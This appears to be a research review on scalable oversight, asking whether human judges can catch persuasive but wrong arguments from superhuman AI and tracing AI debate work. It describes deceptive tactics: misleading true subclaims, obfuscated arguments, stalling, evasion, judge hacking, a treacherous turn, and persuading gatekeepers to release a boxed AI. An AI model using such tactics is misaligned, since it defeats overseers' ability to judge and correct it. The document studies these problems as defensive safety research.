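# Persuasive but wrong arguments from superhuman AI as a limit on human judgment

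## How an argument can persuade and still be wrong

A persuasive argument tends to convince people, whether or not its conclusion is true. A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. People's arguments often have one quality without the other. The difference matters more with AI, because supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor largely consists of hearing its explanations and deciding whether to believe them. A system that argues better than any person might persuade its supervisor even when it is wrong.

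Researchers call the problem of how a weaker judge can supervise a more capable system scalable oversight. The judge decides whether to accept a conclusion and is usually a person, but sometimes, as in *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a trusted AI model stands in for one. In the simplest arrangement, called consultancy, a single AI system argues to the judge for one answer, which may be right or wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot a hard question and must decide whether to trust the reply is in much the same position as the judge.

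*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses a conference timetable as an example throughout. A language model drafts the timetable and claims that it has no conflicts. The claim is false, because Lee is scheduled for the keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and for a panel from 10:15 to 10:45. Now suppose the model adds a page of explanation that goes through thirty other speakers and correctly shows that each of them can get to all their sessions. The organizer reads it and approves the timetable. The argument was persuasive but unsound, because showing that thirty speakers have no conflicts doesn't show that the whole timetable has none.

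A claim is checkable if the judge can settle it correctly with the time, knowledge and tools at hand. The claim that Lee can attend both sessions is checkable, because the organizer judging it only has to compare two lines of the timetable. Checking that the whole timetable has no conflicts could take an afternoon, so that claim isn't checkable for an organizer who has only five minutes.

### The capability-gap argument

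The capability gap is the difference between what an AI system can work out and what its human judge can. According to one argument, which starts from a philosophical account of control, a wide enough gap ends human control altogether.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but nobody had a detailed theory of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons did. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies without a mistake by looking for snow in the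 background, and so would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs, deploys or operates the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Someone who is in the loop only to press a button when a light goes on does not meet this condition.

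The capability-gap argument then runs:

1. People control an AI system only if somebody understands it well enough to answer for it.
2. A superhuman system has reasons for its outputs that no person can understand.
3. Somebody who can't understand a system's reasons doesn't understand the system well enough to answer for it.
4. So nobody controls a superhuman system.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven more or less supply the first line, but not the third. One of their own cases is an airliner's collision-avoidance system, to which pilots defer by default in a split-second emergency. The pilot relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and has a duty to everyone to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do. For that, he needs to understand the system's capabilities and effects, but not every reason behind every swerve.

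Persuasion makes the third line plausible anyway. Engineers can find out what a collision-avoidance system does by testing it. With a system that writes research plans or legal opinions, much of what people know about the likely effects comes from the system's own account of them. If they can't tell its sound arguments from its merely persuasive ones, they understand the effects no better than the reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails the tracing condition to a person who has been manipulated or brainwashed and so acts on someone else's reasons. The same comparison largely applies to an overseer whom the system has persuaded to approve its work.

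More recent work has found the conditions, if anything, harder to meet. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that take dozens of small actions an hour, too many for anyone to review without defeating the point of having an agent. They propose that a person set rules, values and escalation conditions before the agent starts, and inspect the results afterwards. But that inspection includes the agent's own justifications for its choices, which may persuade the person even when they are wrong.

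Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes the matching argument about political authority. On his reading, theories of legitimate government assume that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds. Joseph Raz's theory lets people follow an authority whose reasoning they can't understand, provided that its track record is good, but even this theory needs the assumption, because somebody has to assess the track record independently. This is a good point, and it also applies to the popular proposal to judge a superhuman AI by its results instead of its reasoning. Rost's main finding, that a superintelligent authority would fail on four of six dimensions, is weaker evidence because it is his own assessment of an imagined case. He also thinks institutional design could probably deal with two of the four failures.

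### The reply, and the rejoinder to it

The natural reply is that people need only check simple claims, not understand all of the system's reasons. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) start with the example of a person trying to judge how good a move by the Go program AlphaGo is. They propose reducing any question that is too hard to supervise directly to questions that people can supervise, with AI systems doing much of the work. For instance, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's output to a human judge, so that the judge learns of a subtle error they would otherwise have missed.

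Shah and colleagues say that people's ability to supervise the reduced questions is a hypothesis. If people turn out to be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, Shah and colleagues suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it.

Even if the judge gets every simple question right, a better arguer may still lead the judge from those correctly checked claims to a false conclusion. The arguer can choose which truths to show. It can also use an inference that merely sounds right. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) notes that natural language can make an argument sound persuasive "without making it valid". Or the argument can be so large that even an opposing AI system that knows it contains a flaw can't feasibly find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) is one attempt at a remedy.

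### What being convinced is worth

How much damage this does depends on how often the arguer can make a convincing case for something false.

Suppose a judge faces 200 conclusions, 100 true and 100 false, and doesn't know beforehand which are which. If an AI system can make a convincing case for 95 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones, the judge will be convinced 105 times, and the conclusion will be true in 95 of those cases. Being convinced therefore warrants about 90% confidence.

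If the system becomes more skilled and can also make a convincing case for 90% of the false conclusions, the judge is convinced 185 times and is right in 95 of them, or about 51%. Being convinced raises the judge's chance of being right by a little over one percentage point from the initial 50%.

A convincing argument multiplies the odds that its conclusion is true by the chance of such an argument if the conclusion is true, divided by the chance of one if it is false. This ratio is 9.5 for the less skilled system but only about 1.06 for the more skilled one, whose judge would need 41 independent convincing arguments to reach 90% confidence. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one conclusion in ten is true, a convincing argument from even the less skilled system raises the chance that its conclusion is true to just 51%.

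Each step in an argument for a false conclusion can be as easy to check as comparing two times on a timetable, and the judge can get every step right. The steps are no harder to check than before, but the system has become better at assembling true statements into a case for a falsehood. The judge makes the same kind of mistake as the wolf classifier that relied on snow in the background, by responding to a feature that usually accompanies truth but would be present even if the conclusion were false.

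The 51% figure assumes that the system argues for false conclusions as often as for true ones, so it should not be read as a forecast for real systems. If 95% of the conclusions the system defends are true, a convinced judge can be about 95% confident, even with the more skilled arguer. But the judge could have been that confident before hearing the argument. The confidence depends on the system's honesty, which oversight was meant to establish.

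In the essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes being persuaded by wrong arguments written by humans. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory by Immanuel Velikovsky, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other crackpots. Their theories were about as convincing as Velikovsky's but contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false. He concluded that his sense of conviction was useless in ancient history and that he should defer to the professors.

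A judge who hears several incompatible cases can estimate the rate of convincing falsehoods without knowing any of the answers. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one case and so can't make this estimate.

### Three strengths of the rejoinder

The claim that persuasion defeats human judgment can mean at least three things:

1. Persuasion raises the judge's error rate.
2. Checking the steps of an argument does not by itself justify accepting its conclusion.
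3. No procedure that rests on human judgment can justify accepting what a superhuman arguer concludes.

The claim about error rates should be uncontroversial. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) notes that language models already persuade people well in one-to-one conversation, and that biases lead people to accept plausible but incorrect arguments that fit what they already believe. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) adds that AI systems may learn to exploit such biases. This failure is called judge hacking, and it means winning approval through the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The problem is bad but familiar, since courts and journals also have error rates that people work to reduce.

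The claim about checking steps is also true, and the timetable shows why. Zhang and colleagues count a passed check as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing it, no matter how the model answers. Checking the thirty speakers doesn't meet that standard, because the model chose them and could have picked thirty without clashes whether or not Lee had one.

The organizer does better by writing out the full list of requirements and drawing from it at random, but spot checks are still an inefficient way to find a single well-hidden error. Suppose the list has 200 requirements and exactly one fails. Twenty random draws, with repeats allowed, will all pass about 90% of the time, so the organizer learns very little from them. Getting the chance of missing the failing requirement below 5% takes 598 draws, while reading the list from top to bottom takes 200 checks.

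Some tasks offer much stronger checks. To test whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others, a person can pick a random column of zeros and ones, multiply it through the two original tables in turn and through the claimed product separately, and compare the results. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time, wherever the error is, and passes five tests with a new random column each time at most about 3% of the time.

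Zhang and colleagues prove a result that contradicts the last and most drastic claim, that no procedure will work, at least as a claim about every task. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check the person carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. Then a false claim passes each round with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person keeps a running score that starts at 1, divides it by this bound after every pass, rejects the claim at the first failure, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/*δ*. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is then at most *δ*, however eloquently the AI system argues and however it adapts its answers along the way.

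Persuasion can still undermine the theorem's guarantee through *c*, a floor on human reliability that somebody must fix in advance and that must hold whatever the system replies. With the multiplication test and a person who executes 90% of checks correctly, five passes limit the chance of error to about 5%. If clever, confusing replies reduce the person's reliability to 50%, that limit rises to 24%. Requiring five passes also risks rejecting true claims. At 90% reliability, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives all five rounds is only 59%, even if the system answers every question adequately. Nobody yet has good values for *c*, because Zhang and colleagues' simulations used a second language model as the checker instead of people.

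Absolute claims of another kind don't support the drastic version. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in some specified way. The preprint concludes that no supervisor at any level can certify a general AI system safe once and for all, because the same problem arises again with each supervisor. Even if that is right, it applies to whole systems over their whole future. A person can still answer much smaller questions, such as whether one timetable has a conflict or one multiplication is correct.

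The drastic claim is more plausible where the theorem's conditions don't hold. The theorem covers only statements that are either true or false, and someone must be able to say how likely a false one is to fail each check. The organizer could list the requirements before the model produced any output, but nobody knows how to write such a list for the claim that a research plan is safe, or that a new economic policy will leave most people better off.

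## Before 2018: how a layperson can judge a better arguer

Long before AI, philosophers asked how people can judge someone who argues better than they do. In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC, the orator Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose him. He adds that he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery after his brother, a doctor, had failed to.

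Socrates gets Gorgias to agree that there are two kinds of persuasion. One gives people knowledge, as when somebody teaches arithmetic, and the other gives them only belief. Oratory in courts and assemblies produces only belief, since nobody could teach a crowd such important matters in a short time. Gorgias then concedes that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only to people who don't know medicine. So the orator doesn't need to know medicine, only some device that makes him seem to know more than the doctor to people who don't know medicine either.

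The argument is that persuading an ignorant audience doesn't show that the speaker knows anything. It doesn't imply that rhetoric leads to false beliefs, and the patients were presumably right to take their medicine. The implied remedy is an audience that knows the subject. Unlike Gorgias, a superhuman AI system would know more medicine than the doctors. But the remedy would be unavailable, because every human audience would be ignorant on the questions where the system knew more.

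### Deferring to experts

Perhaps laypeople shouldn't try to judge experts' arguments at all. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it is rational for a layperson to share an expert's belief if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it, even when the layperson could never carry out the expert's inquiry or understand the evidence. Otherwise, the more a culture knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because each member could check a smaller share of what was known.

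Experts are in the same position within their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the right kind. Many of the authors wouldn't know how a given number in their own paper was obtained.

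Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections, but only the expert can tell whether they are any good. The layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems right. Under this rule, a superhuman AI system would judge every objection to its own work.

Hardwig does allow laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert who is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He notes that such personal objections matter more when laypeople raise them than when other experts do, because experts can test a biased colleague's arguments and expose him. A superhuman system would have no human peers who could do this, so people would need another way to establish that it was honest before they had to defer to it under Hardwig's rule.

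### Goldman's five sources of evidence

When experts disagree, Hardwig suggested only suspending belief or, if the experts can be ranked, deferring to the best one. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a novice who hears two experts contradict each other, has no usable opinions of his own on the subject, and can't become an expert before he has to decide.

The novice might gain what Goldman calls direct justification from an argument, by becoming justified in believing its premises and in thinking they support the conclusion. This is hard because many premises are esoteric, meaning only experts can tell whether they are true. Indirect justification comes from watching how the experts argue. If one expert answers every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never does the same, the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct, but can infer that the first expert probably knows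 more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since coached witnesses can produce them too.

He lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use:

1. The arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's.
2. Agreement from other experts.
3. Appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials.
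4. The experts' interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Goldman's methods for assessing experts may deliver less than he hoped, even when the experts are human. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) accepts that he had good reason to tell novices to assess the experts instead of the issue, but doubts that novices can reliably reach a better justified judgment in such cases. Novices do worse still when the expert is a single adviser far more capable than any human.

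### One adviser above every human

A novice with only one adviser has no debate to watch. A human expert could take the other side, but a superhuman system would probably answer everything the human said, whichever side it was on. Its win would show only that it was more capable, which was already known. Goldman's inference from expertise to truth also assumes that experts say what they believe, so it fails when a system knows the right answer and argues for the wrong one. A second AI system of similar ability would give the novice an even debate to watch, an arrangement that researchers have been testing since 2018.

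Agreement from others helps only if they are at least partly independent, as Goldman shows with a short calculation. Suppose an expert endorses 90% of the true claims put to her and 30% of the false ones. Her endorsement triples the odds that a claim is true, which takes an even chance to 75%. A second expert who is equally good and fully independent triples the odds again, to 90%. But if the second expert repeats the first 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, the 80% cancels out and the novice should stay at 75%. If *H* is the claim, and *X* and *Y* are the events that the first and second experts endorse it, the second opinion adds something only if

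P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) > P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*).

Copies of one AI model would tend to share its mistakes. If a copy agrees with 95% of the original's correct endorsements and 80% of its mistaken ones, its agreement raises the novice's confidence in a claim from 75% to just 78%. Separately trained models might provide better evidence, but they learn from much of the same text, so nobody can assume they are independent.

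Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general, and that the proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's own example of worthless agreement is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. This example causes trouble for the principle if the followers chose the guru because his predictions kept coming true. The size of his following is then evidence about him, even though each follower merely repeats what he says. Similarly, an AI system's popularity would be some evidence about it if its users had picked it for results they could check.

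Credentials can't show that someone knows more than the people who award them. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the facts and methods that the examiners consider basic. A medical exam could establish that an AI system knows what doctors know, but not who is right when the system and the doctors disagree.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about a human expert. Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader could learn to be suspicious of the company-sponsored reports without knowing any oncology. An AI developer's commercial interests are just as easy to look up, but the system's own aims, if it has any, come from its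 training and are not listed in any funding statement.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can see that the car runs after the mechanic's repair. A run of such successes is unlikely to be luck, because most of these questions have many possible answers. The novice doesn't need to understand how the expert does it, so the method works as well for a superhuman forecaster as for a human one.

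But a track record covers only questions whose answers come out in time. The only way to learn whether a research plan is safe may be to carry it out. A track record is also evidence only about questions like the ones in it. After an adviser gives 300 correct answers in a row, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that the adviser's error rate is below 1%, provided that the next question comes from the same source. An adviser who can tell which answers people will check could answer those correctly and lie about the rest. Human swindlers already do this when they repay several small loans promptly before asking for a large one.

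In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a related danger he calls the treacherous turn. An AI system with aims of its own behaves well while it is weak, because people would shut it down or alter it if it behaved badly, and stops behaving well once it is strong enough that they no longer can. People could not use a long record of good behaviour to tell a treacherous system from a trustworthy one, because both would have such a record.

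### Refusing to be moved

A layperson who can't tell which arguments to trust could decide to trust none of them. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Scott Alexander draws this policy from his experience with Velikovsky's pseudohistory. If somebody gives him a good argument that mainstream historians are wrong about the Early Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and not change his mind at all. He calls this the correct Bayesian response to a field where false arguments convince just as often as true ones.

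He follows the policy only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. But he thinks most people are right to apply it more widely, because otherwise any swindler or politician could argue them into anything. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies until the medical establishment has assessed them, because many such studies turn out to be wrong.

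Hardwig and Alexander both think that a layperson's sense of a good argument is worth little in such fields. They would disagree about what a layperson should do if a superhuman system contradicted the professors. Hardwig would side with the system as the greater expert, if there were good reasons to think that it had done the work and was honest, while Alexander would stay with the professors.

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl gives a more formal defence of not being moved by an argument in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). To be open-minded towards an argument, in his sense, you must be willing to become less confident of your own view if you spend time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Fantl thinks you sometimes shouldn't be willing. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (Fantl 2024) summarises his case that you can know something is true even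 when you can't find a flaw in a counterargument. Many people, for example, know that things move but can't find a flaw in Zeno's arguments that nothing does. If you know that a conclusion is false, you know that any argument for it is misleading, and you should disregard an argument you know is misleading. Fantl applies this to disputed matters too, such as vaccines and who shot President Kennedy.

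Fantl also argues that ignorance can protect people. Ballantyne (2024) illustrates this in *Let Me Think About It More* with an industry-funded article claiming that nobody has established that smoking causes cancer. A novice who finds no flaw in it has learned very little, because novices would expect to find none even if there was one. An expert who found none would have more reason to worry that the article was right. Against a superhuman arguer, experts would be in the novice's position. A historian of the ancient Near East should expect a superhuman defence of Velikovsky to look flawless, and so shouldn't be much persuaded when it does.

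Ballantyne agrees that the novice can dismiss the article, but he bases this on the expert consensus and the authors' funding. He objects to Fantl's claim that an amateur can sometimes know a thing simply because it feels obvious. Amateurs haven't trained their sense of what is obvious on a representative sample of the evidence, so even when it is right, it is right by luck. Fantl maintains that amateurs can sometimes resist misleading arguments better than experts can. Ballantyne's position is more convincing, at least on technical subjects. But a consensus helps only with questions that experts have already looked into, and Fantl admits that his advice is incomplete unless people can work out what they know.

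All such policies also reject conclusions that are surprising but true. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, and most geologists rejected the idea for about half a century. A layperson who followed Alexander's policy would have reasonably but wrongly sided with the geologists until the 1960s. Alexander accepts this drawback. He says that people who never learn the helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is mistaken.

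A judge who ignores every argument they can't check for themselves loses little when the arguers are human crackpots, because nearly all of them are wrong. The judge loses more when a larger share of an arguer's surprising conclusions are true, and for a superhuman AI system that share might be large. People would want such a system mainly for the things they don't already know, and the judge would miss most of those.

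The policy also doesn't protect against false conclusions that aren't surprising. The organizer who approved the faulty conference timetable was told that it had no conflicts, as they had hoped, so a rule against accepting weird conclusions would not have stopped the mistake. An arguer who knew that its judge followed such a rule could stick to ordinary-sounding falsehoods, or lead up to a strange one in small steps.

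### Are people better judges than this?

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a higher opinion of human judgment. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) and *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people. On their account, people are biased and lazy when they produce arguments for their own views, but much more careful when they evaluate someone else's.

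One of their main pieces of evidence is a puzzle about four cards showing, say, E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back? The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a puzzle of this type in 1998, 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. People could often recognise the argument for the right answer even if they couldn't find that answer themselves.

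Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues devised a neater test in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016). Participants answered reasoning problems and wrote down their reasons. A few minutes later, the researchers showed them one of their own arguments as if another participant had written it. About half of the participants noticed that the argument was theirs. Among those who didn't, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if its answer was wrong.

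This is good evidence that people can tell better arguments from worse ones, and it counts against the idea that they will believe anything. But it doesn't show that they could judge a superhuman arguer. A person can verify the answer to the card puzzle within a minute once somebody explains it, which gives the correct side an advantage unrelated to eloquence. Patrick Laughlin and other psychologists who study groups have long found that a correct minority wins much more reliably on problems like this than on questions of judgment, where the majority tends to prevail. The bad arguments in these experiments were also honest mistakes by students, not arguments selected from thousands of attempts for their persuasiveness.

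Mercier and Sperber's evolutionary argument has the same limit. They say people would have stopped listening to others if it had usually harmed them, so listeners must have ways of protecting themselves. But those defences evolved against human speakers. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect people to cope with human persuaders on average, but no particular reason to expect them to cope with a much stronger persuader.

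### The AI in the box

The first attempt to test this for AI was a game. In the early 2000s, some people who worried about superhuman AI proposed keeping it on an isolated computer, where it could communicate only by text with a human gatekeeper. Others replied that the AI would persuade the gatekeeper to release it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offered to play the part of the AI against people who were sure they would never release one.

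The two players talked by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper had to keep engaging but could refuse release for any reason or none, even after losing the argument. Yudkowsky couldn't offer real money or other real-world rewards, and a release won by a trick of wording didn't count. Both players agreed to keep the conversation secret and announce only the result.

Yudkowsky won the first two games, in 2002, and both gatekeepers confirmed that they had let him out. He later said he had played three more for larger stakes, won one and lost two, and then stopped because he disliked what losing did to him.

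Since no transcripts exist, outsiders don't know why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have accepted a bad argument, or they may have decided that a surprising result would make people take AI risk more seriously, which would be a sensible reason to lose and wouldn't require a false belief. Five games with volunteers can't establish how often such persuasion works, and they are even weaker evidence about a superhuman system because a human played the AI every time. If the reports are honest, though, they refute the claim that a determined person behind a text channel is always safe. The gatekeepers could have followed Alexander's policy by admitting that every argument was excellent and typing "no" for two hours, but at least three who had expected to do something like that didn't.

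In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom takes the possibility further by listing social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an AI system might have, alongside others such as hacking and strategic planning. Such a system could recruit human supporters, persuade its gatekeepers to release it, and influence governments and organisations to act in ways that served its goals. Bostrom therefore sees the gatekeeper as a weak point in any plan to contain an AI system, however secure the other safeguards are. His argument is conditional on a system whose skill at manipulation far exceeds any human's. He does not measure how persuadable people are or show that persuasive skill can keep growing.

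He also considers the risk that an oracle, his term for an AI system that only answers questions, would shape its answers to steer people towards its own aims. As a partial safeguard, he suggests building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all of them agree on it. Under Goldman's condition, this comparison helps only if the other oracles are less likely to agree with a false answer than with a true one, and oracles that shared an aim might well give the same false answer.

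## 2018 to 2020: AI debate and the obfuscated arguments problem

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that a superhuman adviser should argue against a copy of itself, so that the two sides would be evenly matched. The two copies argue about a question in front of a human judge, and only the winner earns a reward.

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Developers would run many such debates and train the systems on the verdicts. After training, a system could answer questions without a debate, because it would have learned that true answers win.

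Neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. To test debate, however, researchers usually have one debater argue for the true answer and the other for a false one. If the honest debater beats every possible dishonest one, a system trained to win should become honest.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They carry on until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

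The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. All the possible points and replies form a huge tree, and the debate follows one path through it. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from that path only because each debater would have taken a better path if they had known of one. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a game and counting the score at the end, without understanding the moves.

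The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues thought only experiments could show whether the claim holds in any particular setting, but they also had a theorem that made it look promising.

### What the theorem promises

Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers up to a million, when there are 78,498. The judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count them all. So Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range. Since her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then has to divide that half in the same way, and so on. After about 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Apart from that test, the judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up at each division.

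Doubling the range adds one more division, so the judge can settle questions that would take far too long to work out alone. The theorem generalises this. A judge with limited time can settle every question in a class called PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow in step with the length of the question. PSPACE contains roughly everything a computer could work out with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a turn limit. A judge who only checks solutions from a single AI system can settle questions in a class called NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller than PSPACE.

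The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime-counting example, Bob must identify which half contains the wrong count every time Alice divides the range. He could do this by counting the primes himself, but a real system might get the total from a formula and have only estimates for the halves. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and didn't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should start from learning, although it says it is "tempting" to read the theorem as showing that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

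Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment without people or language. The debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit, while the judge, a neural network, saw only six pixels. When the six pixels were random, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the pictures, even though the dishonest debater could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to work. The honest debater won on 74.4% when the dishonest one didn't have to name a digit in advance and could switch between wrong digits during the debate.

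The result is encouraging, but neither debater could lie about a pixel, and both used a search program that tried 10,000 continuations before each move. They were much closer to the theorem's perfect debaters than two systems arguing about medicine would be.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that human judges could fail in several ways. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. The theorem suggests that a judge above some threshold of competence is good enough, but nobody knew whether people are above it. A judge might also understand any three statements in a row but lose track of a debate of 100. The researchers hoped that short statements would hinder the kind of persuasion that worked in Yudkowsky's AI-box games, and that the other debater would point it out.

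They also admitted that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. But they thought the obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, was worse because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

One technical problem they left open is especially relevant to persuasion. The halving method works for a simulation only if chance plays no part in it. Suppose Alice simulates a storm with random gusts of wind. She can choose gusts that are each plausible but all push the storm towards the same town. Bob can divide her simulation as often as he likes without finding a wrong step, even though the forecast as a whole is extremely improbable.

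### When the truth loses

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a simple mathematical model of when honest answers win. In the model, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer and then reveals *N* features to the judge, one at a time. They don't lie about the features because the judge could check and penalise them. The judge updates correctly on what the debaters reveal but ignores that they chose it strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

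The correct answer wins if it depends on at most *N* features, because the honest debater can reveal them all without help. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage because the correct answer takes longer to prove. Suppose a conference timetable meets all ten of its requirements, but the judge thinks each is as likely to be met as not. The honest debater has time to demonstrate six of them. The dishonest debater claims that the timetable has a conflict and then changes the subject. The judge's confidence that there is no conflict rises from 0.1% to only 6%, so the dishonest debater wins.

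With other questions, the judge can't settle on an answer until all the evidence is in. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of committee members will vote yes. A judge who knows all the votes but one still has no idea of the answer. And if the judge expects yes votes to be rare, each one that a debater reveals swings the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other, so whoever speaks last has the advantage.

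A dishonest debater can also stall by raising problems that sound serious and take a long time to answer. Alice's passport objection took one statement to make and one to answer. But if each objection takes five statements to answer, a dishonest debater can use up 20 of the honest debater's statements with four objections. The judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression, which may be wrong.

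Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order in which the debaters speak greatly changes how well they do, the debate probably isn't tracking the truth. They also found kinds of question that suit debate, such as those where the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car. Each debater should then use the strongest arguments available. If they also present the strongest first, the judge can stop as soon as the losing side can no longer catch up.

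The dishonest debaters in this model say nothing false and face an opponent who knows everything, but they still win because the debate is too short. The model leaves out one of the honest debater's best moves in a real debate, which is to say that the timetable has no conflicts and challenge the other side to name one. Kovařík and Carey think that such high-level claims are critical to whether debate works. The challenge works well as long as a debater who knows that there is a conflict can also find it.

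### Testing debate with people

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in every role. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the setup in *Writeup* (2020). The debaters stood in for superhuman AI systems and knew more physics than the judge. One debater defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a wrong one. The team aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

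Most of the puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*. Solving them takes little mathematics but a good grasp of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same.) The team wanted questions that judges often got wrong and that had no single decisive argument. They dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but none of the debaters could explain why.

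At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked in statements of up to 350 characters, for judges recruited online. The debates didn't work reliably, even after the team switched to very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each debate and could question the debaters. The team then spent more than a year finding out how dishonest debaters won and changing the rules to stop them.

The simplest trick was evasion. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had an uneven density, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a new question instead. Judges couldn't keep track of who had answered what, so Barnes and colleagues divided the debate into rounds. In each round, each debater supports their position with a few short subclaims and objects to the other's. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the whole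 debate.

This structure made it harder for the honest debater to counter an argument whose subclaims are all true but misleading, like the page showing that thirty conference speakers have no clashes. The debater had to pick a subclaim to attack, and none was false. So the team added a question to every round about which answer the subclaims supported. The honest debater could then accept all thirty subclaims and attack the inference drawn from them.

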